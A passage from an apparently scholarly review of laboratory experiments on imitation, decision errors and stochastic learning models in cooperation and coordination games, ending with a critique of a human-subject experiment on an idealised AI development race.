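Switching becomes more likely as the neighbour's payoff lead grows, which the Fermi rule requires, but the increase is gradual. Defectors also switch less readily than cooperators at the same payoff difference, which the standard rule doesn't allow for. The paper's summary formula adds the spontaneous switching rate to these curves. This appears to count some switches twice, since the data behind the curves already include spontaneous ones.

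### How much of this was imitation?

A defector on the grid usually saw cooperators who earned less than he did. If the best of them earned 40 cents less, his fitted probability of switching to cooperation was 23%, no higher than the 25% for a defector who saw no cooperators. So most moves from defection to cooperation probably did not come from copying success. The evidence for imitation is stronger among cooperators, who were about twice as likely to defect when a defecting neighbour was doing well as when all their neighbours cooperated. But cooperators with defecting neighbours may instead have switched because they were tired of being exploited.

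Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the same 400 students again, this time comparing the 15 fixed groups with the 10 reshuffled ones. About 75% of choices matched those of the most successful neighbour. But defection was almost always the most successful choice, so players who defected for other reasons also looked like imitators. Apparent imitation was almost exactly as common as defection.

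To test how much of the match was coincidence, Grujić and colleagues kept each player's choices but assigned the players randomly drawn neighbourhoods, 10,000 times. The real figure was only slightly higher than the randomised ones, though the difference was statistically significant. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), an earlier experiment on a 13 × 13 grid, had also found that more than 70% of choices were consistent with imitating the best neighbour. In its simulations of strict imitators with the same payoffs, the population ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, never the intermediate level that people showed.

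The same problem affects the fit in the first study. Simulated players who copied the best neighbour or chose at random, at the estimated rates, reproduced the decline in cooperation well. But copying the best neighbour nearly always meant defecting, so the choices counted as random were more or less the observed acts of cooperation, and the good fit is little evidence of why people cooperated.

Grujić and colleagues found that students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had cooperated, while students who had just defected became less likely to cooperate as that number rose. The researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Copying success does not explain the pattern, because it does not depend on neighbours' payoffs.

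Cooperation started at about 70% in both treatments and declined at similar rates, and none of the fitted rules differed significantly between them. Theorists had expected fixed neighbours to help cooperation, because cooperators who copy successful neighbours can form clusters and earn more. In simulations, these clusters appeared only when agents copied the best neighbour without random exploration. With exploration at the measured rate, they dissolved, even on much larger grids.

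People do sometimes imitate. In the Cournot experiments, participants who could see their rivals' profits but knew little about the market copied the best performer more often than chance would explain. The students on the grid knew the payoff table, so they had less to learn from their neighbours' earnings.

### Errors when the best reply is clear

Errors can be measured more cleanly in coordination games, because the best reply is usually also what a player wants to do. In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) had participants play such a game on networks and found that 96% of decisions were best replies to what others had just done. Errors were less frequent when they would reduce the player's payoff more, as under logit choice. Their frequency also varied with players' recent payoffs, in ways that suggest trial and error, and some individuals erred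 more than others. There was little sign that errors clustered in time or among neighbours.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, used a similar game in which each participant played against everyone else. They ran 12 sessions, each with 20 people and 200 rounds. In each round, participants chose action a or b and earned points for every other person who made the same choice. Members of group A earned more from coordinating on a, and members of group B more from coordinating on b. In the first of three versions of the game, members of A earned 57 and members of B earned 33 when everyone chose a. When everyone chose b, they earned 43 and 67. In a third equilibrium, each group played its own favourite, but both groups earned less than in either of the other two.

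Participants knew the game and learned after each round how many people had chosen each action. They couldn't see anyone else's payoff, so they had no way to copy whoever earned most. More than 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. The error rate averaged 7.6% and fell as the session went on.

Errors were far from uniform. The table covers rounds in which a was the best reply. The payoff column shows what each group earned when all 20 chose a. A lone player who then switched to b would earn nothing, so this payoff is also the amount lost by a mistake. The last column shows how often a logit chooser with η = 20 would make that mistake.

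| Game and group | Payoff when all choose a | Observed errors | Logit, η = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, group A | 57 | 2.3% | 5% |
| 1, group B | 33 | 20.9% | 16% |
| 2, group A | 58 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 2, group B | 29 | 18.4% | 19% |
| 3, group A | 58 | 6.5% | 5% |
| 3, group B | 20 | 34.8% | 27% |

Uniform mistakes cannot explain the pattern, because they would give both groups the same error rate. Logit choice does fairly well for a rule with one parameter, although the comparison is rough because it treats the whole population as having settled on a in every round. Intentional mistakes also predict the pattern, since group B would gain from a change of convention. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in these rounds because group B also has less to lose by erring.

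The equilibrium in which each group plays its own favourite separates them better. In the third game, a member of group B earns 16.8 from b at this equilibrium and would earn 15.8 from a. With one point at stake, a logit chooser with η = 20 would err almost half the time. Yet across all rounds in which b was group B's best reply, its members erred only 1.5% of the time. Some of those rounds may have been played at the convention in which everyone plays b, where an error loses 80 points. But the population in this game eventually settled on a, so many of those rounds were probably played at or near the split equilibrium. People seem to have stuck to the action they liked even when it barely mattered, as we would expect if mistakes were intentional.

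Other evidence points to intentional errors. People who erred in one round erred in the next about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for people who had played a best reply. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to signal they were unhappy with the current convention. This resembles the hopeful experimenting that Bergin and Lipman described.

Still, Lim and Neary acknowledge many errors in the unexpected direction. If people had made only intentional mistakes, and made them often enough, the population would have spent much of its time at the split equilibrium, but it never did. When Lim and Neary's regression holds payoffs fixed, the group differences in the first and third games are the opposite of those in their summary.

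### Why the two coordination studies disagree

Mäs and Nax conclude that errors become rarer as the payoff lost by making them grows. Lim and Neary conclude that errors become rarer as the best reply pays more, but that the payoff from the error has no effect. They present this as evidence against logit choice, in which the error rate depends only on the difference between the two payoffs.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the best reply's payoff and the cost of an error are hard to separate. They are equal when everybody follows one convention, since the other action then pays nothing. Away from a convention, the payoff from a rises and the payoff from b falls in strict proportion as more people choose a. Within one group, and as long as the same action remains best, no regression could therefore separate the effect of the best reply's payoff from that of the cost of an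 error. Lim and Neary can do so only by comparing different groups, games and conventions, where preferences over the outcome also differ.

Their result also depends heavily on one of the three games. The effect of the best reply's payoff is clear in the third game and when all sessions are pooled, but absent in the first two games. Four of the 12 individual sessions show it at the 5% level, and three of those are from the third game. Logit requires errors to fall as the best reply pays more and to rise as the error pays more, but no session shows both effects.

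The studies also gave people different information. Participants in Mäs and Nax's experiment did not know the network's shape or what others earned, so a deviation would have been a poor signal. In Lim and Neary's experiment, everyone knew that another group wanted a different convention and saw the total count after each round, so a stubborn minority could hope to be noticed. This may explain why errors came in runs in one experiment but showed little clustering in the other. Lim and Neary add that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six possible payoff levels, compared with 80 in each of their own games, which makes it harder to trace how errors depend on the payoff lost.

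The runs of errors could also arise because some people err more often than others. If a few people err often and the rest almost never do, someone who has erred once is much likelier to err again, whether or not the errors are deliberate. Mäs and Nax found such differences between individuals, and Lim and Neary's regression has no term for them.

Neither result applies to every coordination game. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) ran a coordination game on two kinds of network and found that participants did not simply play best replies, whereas people in the contract experiment mostly did. Simulations of the network game matched participants' behaviour only when they included the rule that participants actually used.

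### What error rates of several per cent imply

Most selection results apply in the limit where errors become vanishingly rare. The lowest error rate measured here is 4%, and the rate on the grid was far higher. Even 4% is hundreds of times too high for the rare-mutation approximation to be accurate in a group of 20 imitators with equal payoffs.

The number of mistakes a path requires also matters less at laboratory error rates. As the error rate approaches zero, a path that takes four mistakes becomes unboundedly more likely than one that takes five. But if 20 people each err independently 7.6% of the time, exactly five errors in a round are only about four times as rare as exactly four, because there are more ways to pick five people. The form of the noise can therefore easily outweigh a small difference in the number of mistakes.

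Large differences in the number of errors needed to leave an equilibrium still matter. In Lim and Neary's first game, three more errors by one group than by the other are enough to leave the split equilibrium. With independent errors at that game's average rate of 10.8%, this would happen about once in 14 rounds. Leaving the convention in which everyone plays b takes nine simultaneous errors, which would happen about once in 9,000 rounds. The sessions moved from the region around one equilibrium to the region around another five to 27 times in 200 rounds. Laboratory groups can therefore escape a strict equilibrium, but sessions of that length mostly test the equilibria that take few errors to leave.

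These waiting times assume that errors are independent. If people who dislike a convention deviate at the same time and keep it up for several rounds, they can overturn it much sooner.

Most models assume a constant error rate, which none of these experiments supports. If random choices on the grid had kept falling by 4% a round forever, each student would have made about 20 in total, more than half of them during the 25 rounds of the experiment. Once these choices stopped, the population would have stayed wherever it happened to be, and a stationary distribution would never have described it. Errors may instead level off as people keep meeting new situations, but 25 rounds are too few to tell.

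A person's noise level can also change between games, so an estimate from one game may not hold in another. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) found that people coordinated more often when payoffs were drawn from a narrower range. They explain this by saying that people have limited attention and adapt it to the payoffs they expect, which would make η depend on the games a person has been playing.

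Even the tendency of noise to favour the safer, risk-dominant convention is in doubt. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced participants settled on the equilibrium with the higher payoff rather than the risk-dominant one, and participants' reactions to deviations did not fit the idea that noise pushes groups towards risk dominance. People may ignore a deviation they understand to be a slip, whereas a myopic best replier would respond to it.

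### Fitting a stationary distribution to an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, compared observed behaviour with a stationary distribution. Pairs of online participants played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then ended with probability 0.2 after each further round. The leader at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

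Winners who had played Unsafe risked losing all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and the results did not support it. Willingness to take risks in a separate lottery task did not predict Unsafe choices.

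In exploratory analyses, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. Being a step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was barely significant, and only when the analysis included first-round choices. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

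In the model, 100 agents revise their strategies by the Fermi rule with mutation. They choose among four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han picked these strategies after seeing how participants responded to each other.

They report two settings. The reference setting, which they describe as a standard choice, has β = 2 and a mutation rate of 0.02. With selection this strong, one strategy dominates in each treatment. At a maximum risk of 10% it is Always Unsafe, and at 60% it is the copier that starts with Unsafe, so nearly all play is Unsafe in both cases. At 90% the copier that starts with Safe dominates, and Unsafe play falls almost to zero. Against an Unsafe opponent this copier stays half a step behind, so it never wins and never faces the setback. These predictions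 are badly wrong in size. They show a sharp drop in Unsafe play between 60% and 90%, where participants behaved the same, and they miss the large amount of Safe play at 10%.

For the other setting, Fernández Domingos and Han fixed the mutation rate at 0.05 to allow for noisy behaviour and found that a selection intensity of β = 0.01 fitted best. With these values, the model reproduces the broad pattern of a small difference between the two higher risks and a larger gap to the lowest.

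The fit is a modest achievement, because the model was fitted to only one figure per treatment, the median frequency of Unsafe choices. It is also unsurprising that the parameters moved toward weaker selection. If payoffs had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common on average, and exactly half of all choices would be Unsafe in every treatment, because swapping the labels Safe and Unsafe turns each strategy into another on the list. Participants chose Unsafe 56% to 64% of the time, so any good fit has to weaken selection a great deal.

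The lowest-risk treatment comes closest to a real test. Fernández Domingos and Han added it after the first wave of data because their updated model predicted a clearer difference there, and participants chose Unsafe significantly more often than in the other two treatments. However, 69% of that group were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the others, and the treatment effect was no longer significant in the regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

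The larger difficulty is that the participants never went through the process the model describes. Each played one race of about nine or ten rounds against one opponent, and could not see how other pairs fared or copy a strategy that had done well elsewhere. The Fermi rule gives a way to turn the game's payoffs into a distribution over strategies, but the experiment doesn't show that people revise their strategies by that rule. Showing this would require participants to play many races and see other players' results in between.
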